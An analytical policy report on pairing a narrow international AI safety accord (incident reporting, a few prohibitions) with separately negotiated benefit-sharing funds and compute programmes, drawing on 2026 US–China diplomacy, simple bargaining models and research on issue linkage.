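# Pairing a narrow AI safety accord with separate benefit-sharing instruments

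## What is a parallel-track design for an AI safety accord?

A parallel-track design splits an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) into separate texts that governments negotiate as one bargain but never merge. One text is a narrow safety accord, whose duties cover only severe risks: loss of control over an AI system, misuse that could kill large numbers of people, and serious incidents. There is also at least one benefit-sharing instrument, which can be a fund, a UN resolution, a programme or a contract that gives other countries money, skills, AI services or compute (the chips and data-centre time needed to train and run AI systems).

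Governments would use a parallel-track design because they disagree about what an AI agreement is for. Some distrust any global authority over AI, and the United States is the most outspoken of them. In September 2026, at the UN Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that talks between countries about AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two months later, President Donald Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as reported in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A government with this view might agree to help prevent a short list of catastrophes, but it is unlikely to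 accept much more.

Many other governments care most about access. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's 2026 debate, compared with five in 2022, and fair access was a recurring theme. India and much of the Global South judge AI governance by who can use the most capable models and on what terms, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. A ministry in a country with no leading AI developer can fairly ask what an accord on loss of control would do for it. The country would have to write a reporting law and hire people to run it, and it would get most of the protection even if it didn't sign.

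### Four arrangements

Negotiators who want both safety duties and wide membership can arrange the texts in four ways.

1. Safety rules alone. Governments agree on duties and offer nothing beside them. The text stays short, and states that see little in it for themselves stay out.
2. One treaty covering both. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the familiar model: states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and an article of the same treaty protects their right to peaceful nuclear energy. A quarrel over the benefits can then hold up the safety rules.
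3. A framework convention with separate protocols. A parent treaty sets general aims and creates a governing conference, and protocols, each with its own list of parties, carry the detailed duties. Governments built climate law this way, with a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. An AI version might have a safety protocol and a benefits protocol. States could ratify one without the other, though both would come before the same conference.
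4. Separate instruments agreed as a political package. Governments settle the accord and the benefit-sharing instruments at about the same time and perhaps announce them on the same day, but no parent treaty joins them. The pieces can differ in legal form and in membership: a treaty among forty states, a General Assembly resolution, a contract with a cloud company. This is the parallel-track design.

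### An imagined accord

Suppose an accord has two parts, and its notification rule requires each party to tell the others about a serious AI incident within 72 hours. The GCSP article suggests this time limit, which matches the one in New York's RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI. The article's definition of a serious incident includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), an autonomous cyberattack that causes harm, the failure of a safeguard against biological misuse, and a significant loss of control.

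The other part is a short list of prohibited activities. Parties may not let an AI system decide on the use of nuclear weapons, help terrorists build biological or chemical weapons with AI, or knowingly release a system that its operators cannot shut down. The list omits large-scale persuasion, one of the four extreme risks on which the GCSP article finds governments converging, because a rule on persuasion would soon affect how each country regulates speech. Only very large models count, meaning those trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which is roughly the reference point in South Korea's AI law and in a Chinese standards framework.

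Two other instruments accompany the accord. A capacity-building fund, with its own board and donors, pays for training, data and testing laboratories so that countries can develop, use and regulate AI themselves. UN members have already adopted resolutions on this theme. A compute-access programme gives universities and public agencies time on data centres owned by companies in frontier states, which are those that host developers of the most capable systems.

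### How tight is the tie?

Suppose donors promised the fund $500 million over five years but have paid $40 million after two. A country that joined mainly for the money wants to stop sending incident reports. How the negotiators tied the accord to the fund determines whether a state may lawfully stop honouring its safety duties if the promised benefits never arrive.

If a clause in the accord suspends a country's reporting duty whenever payments from the benefit-sharing fund fall short, the country may stop reporting. This is legal linkage, a tie written into binding text. If no binding text connects the fund to the accord, the country can protest, delay or use any withdrawal clause the accord contains, but it owes the reports as long as it remains a party. The bargain then depends on expectations, timing and the donors' reputation, which is called political linkage.

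A one-way condition also keeps safety duties in force if the fund fails, but the fund's charter opens the money only to parties to the accord. A country that leaves the accord therefore loses the money. A party that loses the money for another reason still has to report. Strictly, making the money depend on membership is a legal tie too, but under full legal linkage a failure of the fund could also release countries from their safety duties.

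The four arrangements differ in whether a state that has not received promised benefits may stop following the safety rules. With safety rules alone, the question does not arise. Under a single treaty, the state could at least argue that the others had broken a central promise and so released it from its duties. Under a framework convention, the answer depends on whether the drafters made one protocol's duties conditional on the other. With separate instruments, the state normally may not stop, although treaty law has rules about related instruments that can let a tribunal read one text in the light of another.

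In a parallel-track design, safety obligations such as incident reporting continue even if a budget fight in a donor's parliament holds up benefit payments. This is the design's main attraction for frontier states, but a country waiting for the money gives up its best leverage by signing. A one-way condition makes this imbalance worse, because donors can cut off a member that breaks the accord, while the member has no matching remedy if donors do not pay.

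### Why wary governments want a short text

Sovereignty cost is the loss of control over its own policy that a state accepts when it joins an agreement. According to the GCSP article, the American executive order of June 2026 rejected mandatory licensing and told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. An accord that required every party to license such models would take that choice away from the United States. A notification rule would take away less control, but even a hotline between capitals affects national law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, points out that before two governments can warn each other, each needs a domestic system that makes its large AI companies report serious incidents.

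Mission creep is the gradual widening of an agreement's or institution's work beyond what its founders approved. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. Its members added terrorist financing in 2001 and later the financing of weapons proliferation. Most governments would defend each addition, but together they took the body well beyond what its founders agreed to. An office that received AI incident reports could expand its work in the same way, from loss of control to deepfakes to job losses. Kratsios presumably meant something like this when he spoke of "drift".

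### The position in late 2026

By late November 2026, no group of governments seems to have paired an AI safety accord with development benefits in the way the imagined case does. In September, the Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University, described AI governance as moving on three scales at once: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's new universal processes, where the other efforts "might eventually meet", though they had not by late November.

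The American–Chinese deal comes closest to the safety half of the design, though it started badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials went to talks in Switzerland in 2024 hoping to discuss runaway AI. The Chinese delegation treated that worry as close to theoretical and turned the conversation to US technology export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, attribute the failure partly to the US sending technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, gave the newspaper another reason, that Chinese officials regard any American proposal for limits on a capability as a trap. Even so, in November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control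 over the use of nuclear weapons.

Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, and announced its form at the end of Xi's visit to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts the two governments published, which match almost word for word apart from the name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". Both texts provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a further meeting by or in November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, notes that neither government specified when the channel would start, which incidents would justify its use or what each side would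 have to disclose. The announced terms commit the two governments to talk, which is much less than the duty to notify in the imagined accord.

The September deal resembles a parallel-track design in one respect, which is that it came in a package. China's commerce ministry, in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, places the dialogue under the two countries' trade-consultation mechanism, led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, and counts the AI consensus among the results of that round of trade talks. The leaders' other results included a recommendation for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. But the benefits offered alongside the safety item were trade concessions between two rivals. Third countries got nothing from the package, and no published text makes the dialogue conditional on the tariffs.

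Follow-up has been slow. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent had said in a speech that the two governments were establishing the direct channel. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The details were still to come when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* in the Brazilian magazine Veja. Bessent afterwards announced a further understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA did not find this understanding in any written statement from the talks, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Press accounts of the summit do not make clear whether officials held the dialogue's promised November session.

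Shenzhen did put some strain on the political tie. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Three days later Xi still called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The safety talks therefore survived a hostile step on chips, but this is thin evidence, because praising a channel that is not yet running commits neither government to anything. The news was worse for the compute-access half of the design. Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

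### Carnegie's "AI safety in parallel"

The word "parallel" already has another use in this debate. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves the safety of its own systems for its own security, whatever the other does, while the two share some testing methods and learn how the other side regulates. Binding agreements would be a bonus. In a parallel-track design, the tracks are two kinds of text, a safety accord and separate benefit-sharing instruments, rather than two countries.

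In his proposal, Sheehan also argues against the sort of bargain that a parallel-track design involves. He does not want China to offer more safety work in return for looser chip controls, because making AI systems safe is a hard and changing technical problem, and a government that tackles it as a half-hearted concession will not get far. MacCarthy and Schonander also reject any quid pro quo in the talks.

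This seems right about the two countries whose laboratories have to do the work. It applies less to a state with no frontier developer. Under the imagined accord, such a state has to pass on reports and refrain from a few activities, and it could do both competently without much enthusiasm. But reporting still takes some goodwill, because a government that signed only for the fund could interpret "serious incident" as narrowly as the text allows.

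## Which governments need an inducement to join, and when does a separate benefit provide one?

A government that signs only for the fund has little effect on safety if it has no AI developers or large data centres, but its half-hearted membership leaves a serious gap if it makes the chips that every developer uses. Donors therefore have to know whose participation matters before they decide what to offer and to whom.

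### Where the computing power is

Compute is the most useful guide, because training an advanced system takes a great deal of it, and chips and data centres are easier to count than skills or ideas. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (large groups of linked AI chips) and China had 15%, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Those figures are eighteen months old. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that the world's AI compute grows 3.3 times a year, so the shares may have moved.

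The United States and China still account for nearly all the estimated compute behind the frontier models in Epoch AI's database, according to a chart by Dror Poleg that runs to August 2026. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

An accord without either frontier state would miss many of the systems its drafters worry about. Yet a benefit-sharing instrument offers these two governments little, since they would fund it. Each wants restraint from the other, and perhaps trade concessions of the kind they exchanged in September 2026.

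Chip-supply states matter because they could tell the accord's members how many chips leave the factories and where they go, which would be a good check on who is able to train a very large model. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. These states are rich, so a capacity-building fund would not interest them. They would worry more about lost sales, or about retaliation from a great power that objected to the reporting. Taiwan also has no UN seat and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so a treaty open only to UN members would leave out the most important place in the supply chain.

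Countries that host data centres can inspect the buildings and cut off their power. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but capacity is growing elsewhere. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects Europe's AI data centres to draw about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, and the countries outside Europe, China and the United States to reach about 11% of the world's compute between them. The forecast assumes that most announced projects go ahead. If Trump acts on his November statement that American companies may not build data centres overseas, some of those projects will not go ahead.

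A regulatory haven is a state that would let a developer do what the accord forbids elsewhere. It would need little hardware. The imagined accord covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, the chip analysts use as a unit of compute, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 30,000 H100s would reach the threshold in a little over three months. Stanford HAI counts the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s in the world, so a haven would need less than 0.2% of them.

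Most of the UN's 193 members have no frontier developer, no chip industry and few large data centres. Their signatures would give the accord legitimacy, which has some practical use. Neighbours are more likely to help isolate a haven if they think the rules are fair, and an incident can come to light in any country, even one that had no part in building the system. But each of these countries would contribute little, which affects how long a donor will keep paying for its participation.

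### Are a few states enough?

AI safety resembles a public good, something everyone can enjoy whether or not they helped provide it. Public goods usually suffer from free-riding, but in 1965 the economist Mancur Olson described an exception, the privileged group, whose members gain so much from a public good that they will supply it themselves. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues suggest in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that great powers might act this way on AI, for example by setting and enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests and protect others as a side effect.

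On this view, the accord needs only two members, or perhaps ten, because two governments had about 90% of cluster performance in 2025. A small group can agree faster and check compliance with fewer inspectors. It can also act against havens without their consent by refusing to sell them chips. Spending money to bring in the other 180 governments would then add signatures but hardly change the risk.

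The opposite case starts from enforcement. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals for AI treaties and give three reasons why national rules fall short: verification has to span many countries because the hardware supply chain does, harm from AI crosses borders, and states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety. Taken strictly, these reasons support some international agreement, and a treaty among the main chip and data-centre states would address most of them.

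The threshold gives a stronger reason for wide membership. Scholefield and colleagues note that algorithms keep becoming more efficient, so a model of given ability takes less compute each year and the threshold has to come down. The international proposals they collect already set it between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations. At 10²⁴, which one of them uses, 300 H100s could reach the threshold in the same three months or so. Hundreds of universities and companies could assemble 300 chips, and export controls would have trouble stopping them. Epoch AI also tentatively estimates that most AI compute does not go to the leading laboratories, so rules written for a handful of companies would miss a lot of capacity.

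Even a privileged group might not act. Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers making separate decisions may still race each other, which would reduce the safety that everyone else hoped to get without contributing.

The case for an accord among a few states looks stronger for the next few years, while the most dangerous systems still take enormous training runs. It weakens as smaller models gain similar abilities, especially for terrorist misuse, where the user may be far from the developer. An accord could reasonably begin with the frontier states, the chip suppliers and the larger data-centre hosts. Development benefits would give most of these founders little reason to join, but could matter to some newer data-centre hosts, possible havens and the many states that join later.

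### The decision to join

Take a government that compares life inside the accord with life outside it. Either way it enjoys the safety that other members' efforts produce. Joining adds a further safety gain, g, which comes from its own membership. Joining also costs it c, which includes the sovereignty cost as well as the expense of new laws and staff. A benefit worth T may arrive too, with probability p if the government joins and probability q if it stays out. The safety that others provide appears on both sides and cancels, which is the free-rider problem in one line of algebra. The government joins if

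g − c + (p − q)T ≥ 0

As an illustration, let g = 2, c = 5 and T = 10, in arbitrary units per year. Without a separate benefit, the total is 2 − 5 = −3, so the government stays out.

| How the benefit relates to the accord | p | q | (p − q)T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to every country on equal terms | equal | equal | 0 | −3 |
| Political tie: donors favour members, but no text requires it | 0.7 | 0.3 | 4 | +1 |
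| Firm legal tie: only members may apply | 0.9 | 0 | 9 | +6 |

The fund attracts the government only to the extent that joining improves the government's chances of benefiting. If the fund is open to all, doubling its size leaves the total at −3. UN programmes are usually open to all, so by this reckoning even a generous one gives countries no reason to sign a safety accord, though it may create goodwill and be worth having for its own sake.

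In the example, the political tie is a sufficient inducement, but only by a small margin. The gap between p and q must be at least 0.3, which is (c − g) divided by T, and the tie provides 0.4. If a rival supplier offered compute without conditions and raised q from 0.3 to 0.45, the total would fall to −0.5. A poor payment record also narrows the gap, by lowering p. A country deciding in the third year would notice that the fund in the earlier example had paid only a fifth of what an even schedule required over the first two years.

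Drafters can also lower c, the cost of joining. If a shorter text cut it from 5 to 3, the political tie would give +3 instead of +1. Raising the benefit from 10 to 15 would have the same effect but would cost the donors much more. A narrower accord and a larger benefit are therefore substitutes, and a government whose cost of joining is no greater than g needs no inducement.

The donors' choice of what to put into T matters because some benefits reach outsiders anyway. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, divides the possible benefits into resources for developing AI (compute, data, training), access to finished systems, and a share of the profits. It notes that markets may do much of the sharing unaided. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using advanced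 models through a company's servers is falling quickly. For ordinary access to a chatbot, q is therefore nearly as high as p. Training for a regulator's staff, or subsidised time on a large cluster, is harder to find on the market and so makes a better inducement. Among the strategic reasons a leading state might have for sharing, the paper lists making access conditional on a country adopting common safety standards.

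The formula treats the benefit as if it arrived together with the cost, but a government has to pass its reporting law first and then wait for the money. It also holds g fixed. If only members received early warnings of AI incidents, g would rise without any fund, because the warnings would be a club good, meaning that members can share them without using them up and outsiders can be excluded. But keeping warnings from outsiders could make everyone less safe, which is hard to defend in a safety accord. Penalties for non-members would also work, since making it worse to stay out has the same effect as making it better to join. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer came to use both penalties and benefits.

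### When a donor keeps paying

So far p has been a government's guess, but it should depend on whether the donor will want to pay after the government signs.

Let V be what the recipient's membership is worth to the donor each year, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the donor gives to next year compared with this one. When a payment falls due, the recipient is already a member for that year, so the donor has that year's V whether it pays or not. If the donor pays every year, it spends T now and gains V − T in each year that follows:

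−T + δ(V − T) + δ²(V − T) + … = −T + δ(V − T)/(1 − δ)

If it stops paying, the recipient leaves and the donor gets nothing from then on. Paying is the better choice when the sum above is at least zero. Multiplying it by (1 − δ) reduces the condition to

T ≤ δV

With V = 12 and δ = 0.9, the donor will pay up to 10.8 a year, enough to cover the benefit of 10. If the donor government faces an election and cares less about next year, and δ falls to 0.8, it will pay only up to 9.6 and the benefit stops.

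All this assumes that the recipient would leave if the donor stopped paying, and that it could. Suppose the accord requires one year's notice of withdrawal. A donor that stops paying now still keeps the recipient in the accord for another year. The most the donor will pay therefore falls to δ²V, which is 9.7 in the first example, so it would no longer keep paying a benefit of 10. With n years' notice the limit is δⁿ⁺¹V. Five years' notice lowers it to 6.4, and if nobody may leave the accord, it is zero.

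Safety negotiators have good reason to want slow exits from the accord, because a state that can leave overnight can stop reporting just as quickly. But the slower the exit, the less a donor loses by breaking its promise to pay. In the parallel-track design, the fund's charter resolves this tension only if it binds donors to pay. If donors pay everything in advance, they bear the risk instead, because a recipient can take the money and leave the accord.

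Even where the law allows a quick exit, the recipient's threat to leave may not be credible. In the example, the recipient loses 3 a year by staying without the benefit, so it would leave. But if 4 of its 5 units of cost were one-time expenses, such as drafting a law and setting up an office, membership would cost 1 a year once it had spent them and bring a safety gain of 2. The recipient would then stay without the benefit, and the donor can work that out.

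The condition is hardest to meet for the countries that most need the money. V is large for a state that makes chips or hosts big data centres, and for a plausible haven. For a small state with none of these, V consists mostly of legitimacy. Suppose such a state's membership is worth 5 a year to the donor and δ is 0.9, so the donor will pay at most 4.5. Under the firm legal tie, the state would join for a benefit of 3.3 (its net cost of 3 divided by 0.9), so a bargain is possible. Under the political tie, it would need 7.5 (3 divided by 0.4), so no payment satisfies both sides.

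The constraint is looser when the benefit is worth more to the recipient than it costs the donor. Idle time in a data centre, for example, costs its owner little but may be worth a great deal to a university that could not otherwise buy it. Donors may also pay for reasons unconnected with the accord, such as export sales, influence or generosity, in which case V does not have to cover the whole cost. The constraint can tighten when several donors share a fund, because they can free-ride on each other. A government that supplies a tenth of the money may expect the other donors to cover the gap if it skips a year, and they may expect the same.

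### Sharing knowledge instead of money

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, studies a related problem with a formal model of a technology race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs.

The model has two states, one of which starts ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to fund research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes a failure, such as an accident, that hurts both states. At some unknown point, a discovery will turn out to be "transformative AI". The state that reaches it first gains a lasting advantage, and the other bears a lasting loss. At the end of any period, the leader can share some of its knowledge with the other state.

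The laggard could agree to stop researching if the leader passes on one older piece of knowledge each time it makes a discovery, which keeps the gap between them the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing permanently. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to arrive first, the laggard gets a growing stock of tested knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer failures.

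Whether the bargain holds depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. If ordinary advances bring only modest profits, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up on its own or accepts a deal. If ordinary advances are so valuable that the laggard would race from any distance, and the stakes of the final breakthrough are high, the bargain holds only when the laggard is neither too close nor too far behind. In one of the paper's worked examples, it holds when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader sees too little danger to share. If losing is less harmful and everything else stays the same, the bargain fails at every distance because the leader has less to fear.

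Stafford and Trager then let the leader pay cash instead. Because the laggard is no longer learning, the gap grows and the most the leader is willing to pay shrinks. In some cases the leader eventually gets far enough ahead to stop paying without provoking a race. The laggard foresees this and would rather start racing just before it happens. The leader foresees that too and would stop paying earlier, and the same reasoning repeats back to the beginning, so neither side agrees to the deal. In the donor's condition, V falls every year until T is larger than δV. Cash deals unravel in this way when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the transformative one is far off, though for some parameter values cash is the only thing that works in the model.

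The model makes strong assumptions. There are only two states, each controls what its companies share, and shared knowledge carries no risk of failure for the state that receives it. Neither state can attack or sabotage the other, or choose how much to spend on safety. In the basic version, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this in two extensions, one where the laggard can research in secret and one where the leader can hide its discoveries, and find that a deal is still possible for some parameter values. They do not draw firm policy conclusions.

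The model only partly fits a narrow safety accord. Its laggard gives up a race that it might win, but most countries that would draw on an AI fund are not racing, and the imagined accord would not require them to give up research. A state with no AI developer also cannot threaten to resume racing. The model applies better to a few middle powers that could mount a serious programme of their own.

By Stafford and Trager's logic, training a country's engineers and regulators should be a more durable inducement than cloud credits. A donor cannot take back skills, and a country that has acquired them becomes more capable, so its membership is worth more to the donor each year. With access to a model on a company's servers, the company can switch it off and the user learns little about how the model works. Stafford and Trager mention that kind of access as an alternative but do not model it. The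 drawback of training is that the same skills would make the country a more capable haven if it later left. The nuclear record they review is mixed on this point. Some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, while one of those studies also finds that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

### What research on issue linkage adds

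Political scientists call the practice of negotiating separate matters together issue linkage. The classic economic account is Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett's *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979). They observed that an agreement can benefit two countries taken together and still fail because one of them loses by it. The winner could pay the loser, but governments often find open payments politically impossible. Adding another issue on which the gains run the other way can compensate the loser instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a frontier state gains 8 from a safety accord and its partner loses 3, while the partner gains 10 from a compute programme and the frontier state loses 6. Each deal would fail alone because one side loses, but together they leave the frontier state with a gain of 2 and the partner with a gain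 of 7. Tollison and Willett also noted that every added issue complicates the bargaining and makes the value of the whole package harder to judge.

*Negotiation Arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) showed that adding issues or parties can destroy a possible agreement as easily as create one. A new issue can enlarge the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal if the parties value the issue differently, or eliminate that set if the issue is more divisive than the original ones. Export controls seem to have been a harmful addition to the 2024 talks in Switzerland. A compute programme could have the same effect, because it would bring chips, and therefore export controls, back into the negotiations.

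Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) models treaties among identical countries that nobody can force to join. Such a treaty attracts many members only when cooperation adds little to what countries would do anyway. When the gains from cooperation are large, countries are strongly tempted to let others do the work, and few sign. His *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001) finds that side payments do little to raise membership among similar countries but can raise it when countries differ sharply, because those with the most at stake can pay the others to join.

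Countries differ sharply in AI. But in an environmental treaty of this type, rich countries pay others to make real cuts in pollution, whereas most of the risk from frontier AI comes from the countries that would be paying. Paying a state with no developer reduces risk very little, which is the same difficulty as the small V. Barrett's result supports paying states that host developers and likely havens much better than it supports paying everyone.

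The statistical evidence comes from other fields. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, studied European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945. Most earlier work had looked only at signed treaties, which cannot show whether linkage helped governments to sign. Poast added data on failed negotiations to a database of concluded alliances and used matching, which compares talks in which someone offered trade terms with otherwise similar talks in which nobody did. Offers of trade linkage raised the probability of agreement substantially, by 36 percentage points in an earlier version of the analysis. His related work found no such effect for talks between 1815 and 1859, so the result may depend on the period.

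Matching can only adjust for what the researcher can measure. Diplomats may have offered trade terms when they already sensed that a deal was close, in which case the estimate would credit the offers with agreements that were coming anyway. Alliance talks also involve a few states that badly want each other's help, unlike a frontier state's effort to recruit an accord's hundredth member.

Poast's article is still encouraging for a parallel-track design, because he defines linkage as negotiating several issues at once for joint settlement, which separate texts allow. His evidence on whether states keep their promises afterwards is less helpful to the design. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) studies buffer states, countries caught between two rivals, which have trouble holding allies to their commitments. Trade provisions made those commitments more credible, but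 linkage in this study means combining the issues in one agreement, which a parallel-track design deliberately avoids.

In *Arguing about Alliances*, his book on the same negotiations, Poast names two conditions under which talks end without a treaty: the parties' war plans are incompatible, and some of the parties have attractive alternatives. The second is close to what q measures, and it suggests that a country with several competing offers will be hard to bring in however well the donors package theirs.

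Trade talks offer evidence on how firmly negotiators should link issues. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, examined American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade, one of the hardest areas for governments to open. Her working paper, *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (2001), covers 267 farm-product cases from 1970 to 1999. She classified each outcome as no, minor or major liberalization and scored how strongly the talks linked farm and industrial issues. Talks on farm products alone scored 0, loose multi-sector talks 1, the Tokyo Round of world trade talks (1973–79) 2, and the Uruguay Round (1986–94) 3. In the Japanese cases, with other factors held constant, the strongest link made major liberalization 70 percent more likely than no link. It also helped in the European cases.

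Davis attributes the effect to domestic politics. When a trade deal is all or nothing, manufacturers who want its industrial half lobby for the farm half as well. Universities, start-ups and ministries that want compute might similarly lobby for a safety accord, but only if they believe that getting the compute depends on their government signing.

The top score belongs mostly to one negotiation, the Uruguay Round, so her estimate may partly reflect other things that were special about it. More importantly, she leaves out informal linkage. She argues that leaders connect issues in their heads in nearly every negotiation, so there is no variation to measure. The political tie in a parallel-track design is close to this informal linkage, so her figures cannot show how well such a tie works.

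The Tokyo Round of trade talks began as a single undertaking but ended in ten agreements that countries could join one by one, with farm products in loose side deals. Davis regards the link between farm products and the other issues as very weak in practice. In the Uruguay Round, several Latin American governments walked out of a 1990 meeting and refused to discuss anything until the United States, Europe and Japan offered a serious farm package. The next year the head of the trade organisation put all the parts into one draft. A package of separate AI instruments with separate memberships would look much more like the Tokyo Round. Countries that want the benefits could still borrow the Latin American tactic and refuse to settle the accord until the donors settle the fund, but they would have to do so before signing.

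## Which AI proposals pair safety rules with benefits, and how do they tie them together?

Researchers have published proposals for AI treaties since 2023, and most of them promise something to countries without a leading AI developer. This may be a duty to pay, a right to buy chips or a single sentence about good faith. Only some proposals make the promise depend on obeying the safety rules.

### "Chips for Peace"

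A lot of later work builds on O'Keefe's essay *Chips for Peace* (2024). The title echoes "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe wants the United States and its democratic allies to lead a group of states that make three commitments together.

Under the safety commitment, each member would hold frontier AI systems developed or deployed on its territory to common standards, which O'Keefe limits to global catastrophic risks. Models without dangerous capabilities would stay entirely under national law. An intergovernmental organisation would write the standards and check compliance through inspections and peer reviews. The commitment is about as narrow in subject as the imagined accord, but it would require much more of governments than incident reports.

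Under the benefit-sharing commitment, the states that stand to gain most from frontier AI would have to pay for programmes that spread the gains, especially to members in the Global South. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to help design the package from the start, because many think that nuclear assistance through the IAEA fell short, and because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. He names no sum, and he concedes that arms-control bodies have always had trouble raising money.

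Members would also coordinate export controls on chips, and perhaps on cloud computing and model weights. These controls would make the safety standards enforceable, since a member that broke the standards would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software.

That legally ties the safety rules and benefits together in a single package, but it binds the members unequally. Expulsion is a serious threat to a country that imports its chips but a weak one to the United States, whose companies design them. O'Keefe proposes no separate penalty for a donor that stops paying. He worries more about recipients that take chips or model weights and then leave, so he wants benefits that are "robust to their defection".

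The idea of offering technology in return for good behaviour is slightly older than his essay. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international body that would pool money from its members and from development programmes, acquire or build AI systems, and distribute them where companies do not. Membership could depend on a country accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI, but those commitments would not depend on membership.

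### Buying participation

O'Keefe defends benefit-sharing partly as a moral duty. In a strategic argument that builds on his essay but relies much less on morality, a frontier state could use the gains from AI to pay other countries to join a safety coalition, or to secure its own lead. To secure its lead, the United States might pay rivals not to race and suppliers to keep selling to it, then use the extra time to test its own systems more carefully. A country that took such a payment would be helping to keep itself behind, which is a much larger concession than joining a narrow accord.

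What a state asks for in return should depend on how much it concedes. Money, disaster-forecasting tools or monitored use of a slightly older model would barely change the balance of power between giver and receiver. A vote on how the next model is trained, or unmonitored use of the best one, would shift power to the receiver. A state with no AI developer might accept the money or the monitored model, but a state that had to close a serious AI programme probably would not, because it would be giving up a source of power for a service the other side could cancel.

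The strategic argument does not depend on how the benefits are tied to the safety rules. A frontier state could make its promise more believable with a ratified treaty, staged payments, or an escrow, in which a neutral party holds assets and hands them over if the state breaks its word. It could also rely on a political tie, its record of paying what it promised. These work only if breaking the promise would hurt the state. If one country's AI gave it an overwhelming advantage, the others might be unable to penalize it, and states that expected this could refuse the deal now.

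*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Dennis and colleagues, describes three motives for sharing benefits. One is strategic, and the others are economic growth in poorer countries and technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to shape its own AI instead of depending on foreign systems. These motives can conflict. A frontier state that makes access conditional on safety rules may consider the condition fair, while a government that wants self-determination may consider it coercive.

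Their paper lists options but does not draft a treaty. Funding could come from AI companies' profits or from tax revenue. They suggest that willing donors start at once with low-risk help, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development. Donors would discuss larger bargains in a dedicated forum, possibly the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Help given before an accord exists cannot be conditional on joining it, but it could show that a donor pays, which would make a later conditional offer more believable.

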